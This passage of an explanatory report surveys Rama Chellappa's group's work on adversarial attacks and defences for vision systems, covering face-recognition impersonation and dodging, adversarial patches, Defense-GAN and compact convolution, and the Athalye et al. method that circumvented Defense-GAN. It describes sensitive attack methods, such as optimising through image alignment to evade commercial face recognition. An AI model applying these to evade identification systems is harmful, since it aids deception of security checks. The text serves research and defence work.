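*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), which cites DiffProtect as earlier work, describes a newer attack that probably has the same threshold problem. It reports an average impersonation success of 84.86% at a nominal false accept rate of 1%, but 4.31% of the unaltered photographs also matched the target.

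### Impersonation is not the same as privacy

The 2023 tests of DiffProtect measured only impersonation, where an altered photograph matches a chosen target. Someone who wants to avoid recognition needs dodging, which means the photograph no longer matches its owner. If the threshold for a match is 0.30 and the photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to the target and 0.60 to its owner, the impersonation has succeeded, but a search for the owner would still find the photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier work showing that successful impersonation doesn't guarantee dodging in black-box attacks. DiffProtect's loss rewards similarity to the target but has no term that penalises similarity to the owner. Ahmadieh and Karimian's loss has such a term, although their main results are also for impersonation.

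Leaving out the alignment step makes dodging look much more effective. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a standard attack that repeats small gradient steps on the pixels. It prevented a match with the person pictured 54.8% of the time on whole photographs, but only 24.4% of the time after the same files went through a realistic alignment step. In a smaller test of 99 photographs, it succeeded 72% of the time on whole photographs in the laboratory and 13.1% of the time on Face++. The perturbation had been tuned to one way of shrinking the picture, and alignment samples the pixels differently.

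Recognisers are still vulnerable. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the attack's optimisation, success on Face++ rose from 13.1% to 56.6%. A user who relied on the published rates for an ordinary pixel attack would be much less protected than they expected, but an attacker who knew how deployed systems prepare images could still fool many of them.

### Patches that blind object detectors

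The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded DiffProtect through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, according to The Debrief. The same programme funded *Segment and Complete*, which is mainly a defence paper. It uses existing methods to attack detectors in order to test its defence.

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class. An adversarial patch is a small region, often a square, whose pixels the attacker can change without limit. The patch doesn't need to be faint, so an attacker can print it and place it in a real scene. Depending on what the attacker optimises, a patch can hide objects, change their predicted classes or make the detector report objects that aren't there. It can affect detections well beyond its edges because detectors use an object's surroundings to help identify it, and each unit deep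 in the network responds to a large part of the image. Earlier researchers had used physical patches to make detectors miss a stop sign or a person.

The defence uses a network called a segmenter to mark each pixel as patch or not patch, then blacks out the patch and gives the remaining picture to the detector, which needs no retraining. The group trained the segmenter on 55,000 attacked images, then trained it further on patches designed to fool it. This second stage needs no human labelling because the exact location of each inserted patch is already known.

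The segmenter may still miss part of a patch, especially if the attacker is trying to mislead it. A second step, shape completion, fills in the gaps by assuming that the patch is a square of s by s pixels. The algorithm compares a square at every possible position with the segmenter's marks, and blacks out each square that differs from them in at most γs² pixels, where γ is now an error allowance. The real patch is one of the squares compared, so the algorithm is certain to cover all of it if the segmenter's errors stay within the allowance. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and an illustrative γ of 0.2, the segmenter could get 2,000 pixels wrong and the patch would still be completely covered. If the patch's size is unknown, the algorithm tries several sizes.

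This guarantee covers only the removal of the patch, and it holds only if the segmenter is accurate enough and the assumed patch size and shape are correct. The detector may still miss objects afterward. Blacking out the area also hides anything behind it, though an opaque patch would have hidden it anyway.

The main test used 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels at a random place in each. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counted as correct if it had the right class and the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and designed the patch to defeat both it and the detector (an adaptive attack).

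| Defence | No patch | Patch aimed at the detector | Patch aimed at detector and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Training the detector on attacked images | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression seems to work well until the attacker takes it into account, and then most of the benefit disappears. Segment and Complete lost only one point under the strongest adaptive attack the group could find. Most of that resistance came from training the segmenter against attacks aimed at it. With only the first stage of training, the segmenter scored 18.7 under adaptive attack. The second stage raised the score to 40.5, and shape completion raised it further to 44.0.

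Shape completion mattered more on xView, a collection of overhead images. The detector scored 27.2 without a patch and 5.3 with a 100-by-100-pixel patch. Under adaptive attack, the trained segmenter alone raised the score to 15.4, and adding shape completion raised it to 22.1. The defence also held up against circles, triangles and other patch shapes of the same area, although it was trained only on squares. It weakened when the attacker made the patch fainter, because the segmenter had less to detect.

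The evidence from physical patches is much more limited. The group trained the segmenter on photographs of 54 printed patches from the existing APRICOT collection and tested it on 138 photographs of six others. A patch succeeded if the detector reported the patch's target object at its location with enough confidence. The defence cut the number of photographs in which this happened from 11 (7.97%) to three (2.17%). The attack was weak even without the defence, probably because the patches were built against other detectors, so this test doesn't show how the defence would cope with a strong printed patch.

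That gap also appears in work outside Chellappa's group. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences on a common benchmark but left tests against patches printed on clothes or cars to future work.

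## What has Chellappa said in public about the weakness of vision systems?

In December 2018, Chellappa spoke about adversarial attacks at a two-day workshop in Berkeley, California. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, organised it with money from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Chellappa chaired the planning committee. Casola and Ali (2019) summarised the talks in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*, mostly paraphrasing the speakers.

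### An old problem in statistics

Chellappa told the workshop that nobody should be surprised when small perturbations break deep networks. He described the networks as hierarchical non-linear regression models, and statisticians have long known that a few bad data points can ruin a regression. Robust statistics studies methods that resist such points. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3. If a typing error turns the 5 into 500, the average rises to 102, but the median, or middle value, is still 3. Chellappa saw adversarial examples as another case of outlier detection, a long-standing issue.

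Terry Boult of the University of Colorado, who spoke on the same day, limited this comparison by distinguishing adversarial images from outliers. An outlier lies far from the rest of the data, as 500 does among single digits, but an adversarial image is almost identical to a normal one. It may stand out more in the network's internal features than in its pixels. Boult's team had built a check on those features, called OpenMax, and then an attack that got past it by making the altered image's features match those of a different class.

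Chellappa also thought that adversarial examples were much easier to deal with if a person reviewed the system's output. This makes sense for many attacks, because the altered image still looks normal to a person, who can see that the system's answer is wrong. Human review helps less when nobody has a reason to look. For example, if someone on a watch list alters a photograph so that the system finds no match, an examiner may have no alert to check. Hany Farid, who studies faked images, told the same workshop that detection methods relying on a human reviewer don't scale.

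Other speakers used stronger language, including Joysula Rao of IBM, who called image recognition models "brittle and easily breakable". In the discussion after Rao's talk, Chellappa said that no one was claiming AI worked, and that deep learning shouldn't be called AI because it had no statistical backing.

Much of his own talk was about what did work. He said face recognition systems could now accept around 90% of true matches on a difficult collection of photographs, with a false accept rate of one in 10 million. He described an experiment in which the best algorithm performed much like a forensic face examiner. Combining human and machine judgements was more accurate, and he saw similar opportunities in medicine, especially in reading tissue samples.

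Neither result measures resistance to an attacker. Boult, whose university belonged to the same Janus research team as Maryland, reported that his feature-matching attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against every record in a stored gallery. His attacks that used a surrogate model were less reliable, though some untargeted ones worked on several commercial systems.

### Defense-GAN redraws the image

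Chellappa presented two defences from his group at the workshop. The first was *Defense-GAN*, which the same intelligence office had funded through IARPA. It changes the classifier's input without modifying the classifier.

The defence needs a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. The group trained G only on unaltered images. When a new image x arrives, the program searches for the list of numbers that makes G draw the closest copy:

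$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|^2$$

The classifier receives the copy, $G(z^*)$, instead of the original. Since G has learned to draw clean digits, the copy should keep the digit and lose the perturbation. The search needs enough steps to draw the right digit, but with too many it starts to reproduce the perturbation as well. The main tests used 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points. The group acknowledged that it may be hard to choose the right settings without knowing the attack.

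The table gives accuracy on MNIST for four classifiers under the fast gradient sign method, which changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range. The black-box attacks used two surrogates, so the last column gives two values.

| Classifier | No attack | White-box, no defence | White-box, Defense-GAN | Black-box, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 93.1%, 91.4% |
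| B | 96.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 90.6%, 88.4% |
| C | 99.6% | 33.1% | 98.9% | 93.6%, 92.2% |
| D | 99.2% | 3.8% | 98.0% | 92.7%, 91.6% |

The defence also did well against the Carlini-Wagner attack, a stronger method that searches for a small perturbation over many steps. Accuracy was 92% to 99% with Defense-GAN and 3% to 14% without it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy under black-box attack was only 37% to 59%, but the perturbations were so strong that even people would find the pictures hard to classify.

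All four classifiers in the table were more accurate under white-box attack than under black-box attack, which should have raised suspicion. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra knowledge should never make an attack weaker. If it does, the white-box attack probably isn't working properly.

### How other researchers got past it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists that pattern among the signs of a defence that hides its weaknesses instead of removing them. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient. To calculate it through Defense-GAN, an attacker has to work backwards through all 200 search steps, and over that many steps gradients tend to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Chellappa's group had presented this as an advantage. Athalye and colleagues called the effect "obfuscated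 gradients" and showed that attackers could work around it.

They first attacked the principle of the defence. They searched the images that the generator can draw and found some that looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return each of these images unchanged, because the closest match the generator can draw is the image itself, so its accuracy under this attack would be 0%. The real program's search is imperfect and often returns a slightly different image, which spoils the attack.

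Their second attack works on the real program. If g is the defence and f is the classifier, the attacker runs the image through both as usual, but calculates the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \ \text{evaluated at}\ g(x)$$

This is a reasonable approximation because the defence is designed to return an image close to its input. Errors in single steps matter less over many steps. The attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy on a task where an ordinary classifier scores about 99% without an attack.

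Defense-GAN did better than most of its competitors. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on attacked images. The designers' claims for the better of these two held up, but it classified only 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps.

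### The dispute over 55%

Athalye also spoke at the Berkeley workshop, where he said that attacks were outpacing defences. According to Casola and Ali, Chellappa suggested that Athalye reconsider his conclusion that defences weren't robust, given the 55% accuracy on MNIST. Chellappa wanted researchers to describe both when systems work and when they fail. He added that many of the real-world problems Athalye described could disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm.

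In his talk the next day, Chellappa called Defense-GAN only partially robust, cited the same 55%, and said that no universal solution existed. The two statements are compatible but differ in emphasis. The 55% is the accuracy that remained after the best attack Athalye and colleagues had found, so it is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. The summary of Chellappa's talk doesn't include their 0% result for a perfect version of the defence.

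Chellappa also warned that methods based on MNIST might not work on real vision problems, and he urged researchers to test defences on harder tasks such as face verification. The warning applies to his own group's research, because the main tests of Defense-GAN, UPSET and ANGRI used small, simple images.

### Compact convolution limits how far features can move

The second defence he presented, from *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution* (Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2017), changes the classifier itself. To improve face verification, the group had already trained networks to scale every feature vector to the same length before the final classification step. Ranjan and colleagues tested whether the same scaling would resist attacks, then extended it to every layer.

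An ordinary convolutional layer multiplies each small patch of its input, x, by a set of weights W. A compact layer first divides the patch by its own length:

$$y = W^T \frac{\alpha x}{\|x\| + \delta}$$

Here α is a scale that the network learns and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If α is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A perturbation that stretches the original vector to (6, 8) doesn't change this result, but one that turns it to (4, 3) changes the result to (0.8, 0.6).

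Ranjan and colleagues start from Goodfellow and colleagues' point that in a linear classifier the total effect of tiny changes grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs. The input's length grows roughly with √n, so dividing by it makes the shift grow with √n instead of n. However, the division shrinks the original score by the same factor, so a purely linear classifier with no added constants would pick the same class with or without it. If the method helps, the benefit must come from the weights the network learns under this constraint.

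The table shows accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. Label smoothing, an existing technique, trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 90% instead of 100%. The ImageNet attack was much weaker than the others, changing each pixel by one brightness step.

| Network | MNIST, change of 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | ImageNet, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.8% | 14.3% | 10.1% |
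| Label smoothing alone | 44.3% | 54.1% | 20.2% |
| Scaling in the last layer only | 60.3% | 63.7% | 13.9% |
| Compact convolution | 81.4% | 69.7% | 12.7% |
| Compact convolution and label smoothing | 89.7% | 76.8% | 23.5% |

The large gains on small images nearly disappear on ImageNet, where compact convolution alone raised accuracy under attack by less than three points. It raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs more, from 60.5% to 68.0%.

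Even the results on small images look too favourable, because stronger attacks still worked. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the compact network on every MNIST digit and on 99.95% of CIFAR-10 images. Label smoothing lowered those rates only to 96.5% and 99.1%.

In two of the group's own CIFAR-10 tests, the network with compact convolution and label smoothing looked much stronger against DeepFool than against the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool moves an image step by step towards the nearest class boundary. The network stayed 74.2% accurate even when DeepFool could change an image, treated as a vector of 3,072 numbers, by half its length. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change with an average length of only 0.47, which is less than 2% of the length of an image with values around 0.5 (about 28). DeepFool evidently missed small perturbations that would have fooled the network.

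The defence still made attacks somewhat harder. The average change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.28 for a standard network to 0.47 with compact convolution and label smoothing, and to 0.72 when the group scaled only the last layer's features.

### The book and later interviews

In later statements to general audiences, Chellappa discussed ordinary failures more than attacks. *Can We Trust AI?* (Chellappa and Niiler, 2023) covers the history of AI and its uses in medicine and driving. The publisher's description lists bias and the safety of self-driving cars among the concerns about AI but doesn't mention adversarial attacks. A review in *Inside Higher Ed* called the book's answer to its title question "a qualified affirmative".

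Chellappa brought up attacks in *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a Singularity Radio interview from around the time the book came out. He said that regulators need staff who understand how AI systems behave under adversarial conditions, and he raised the possibility of someone hacking a car's software to make it turn the wrong way. He said his group was working on such problems.

In the interview, he mainly argued that algorithms are easier to inspect than humans. He said he could probe an algorithm to find where it fails and then fix it, for instance through adversarial training. His example was bias by skin tone and gender, which the group had found in its face recognition system from the Janus programme. The group developed training methods to reduce the bias without starting from scratch.

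Probing is less conclusive when a system faces an attacker, who may find faults that the tests missed. Chellappa's group tested Defense-GAN with three white-box attacks, but Athalye and colleagues later found a fourth that worked much better.

Chellappa also compared AI with medicines, which regulators approve with warnings about side effects. A developer whose vehicle detector fails in rain should tell users not to rely on it in rain. Drivers can follow that warning because they can see the rain, but a useful warning about a perturbation they can't see is harder to write.

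He was optimistic throughout the interview, saying that no technology is perfect but that people should take advantage of what AI offers. He said the effort to build fully autonomous cars had already produced lane warnings and better reversing cameras, though he doubted that a car could soon drive itself everywhere. He also thought people judge machines more harshly than humans, since thousands die in ordinary car accidents every year while a single autonomous car hitting a lamppost causes an outcry.

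Chellappa wanted people to make the final decision. He offered cricket, where umpires use ball tracking and microphones to check close decisions, as a model for doctors working with AI. But he would not go as far as cricket, which lets the technology overrule the expert.

A few months later he joined a public discussion at Johns Hopkins, which Baltimore Fishbowl's *AI is here to stay but don't be afraid* reported in March 2023. He said that algorithms lack common sense, and that "a Tesla that's driving well in Indiana won't do well in Mumbai". The warning about deliberate manipulation came from another panellist, the technology executive Peter Levin, who said that altered data could make an algorithm detect a weapon where there was none, or miss one that was there.

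### Did the attack research shape his views?

It is plausible that building UPSET and ANGRI made Chellappa more cautious about vision systems, but there is no clear record of this. The dates make it possible, since his group released the attacks more than a year before the Berkeley workshop. However, the summary of his workshop talk names neither attack, and he didn't mention them in the radio interview. His group's defence papers also make little use of them. *Defense-GAN* doesn't cite the UPSET paper, and Ranjan and colleagues name six methods in their review of earlier attacks, but not UPSET or ANGRI.

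His statements point more directly to other influences. At the workshop, he traced his lack of surprise at adversarial examples to robust statistics and to time series models from the 1970s, when he was a student. He told Singularity Radio that he took his first AI course in 1978, when the field was recovering after early rule-based systems had failed to meet expectations.

The remark about Indiana and Mumbai fits a different part of his research, on how systems perform on data unlike their training data. A car can fail in an unfamiliar city without being attacked. At the workshop, Chellappa had presented a method for training a network on computer-generated street scenes and adapting it to real ones. The network labels each part of a scene as, for example, road or building, and the method raised the average overlap between its labels and the correct ones by 9.1 points.

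Chellappa's public views connect most clearly to his research on attacks through his work on defences. He was discussing Defense-GAN and its 55% accuracy when he told the workshop that no universal solution existed. His group had also connected attacks with face recognition by 2017, when Ranjan and colleagues warned in their research on compact convolution that a suspect could use an adversarial image to avoid identification. Chellappa was still speaking on the subject in 2026, when the winter school on biometrics listed his lecture on defending such systems.
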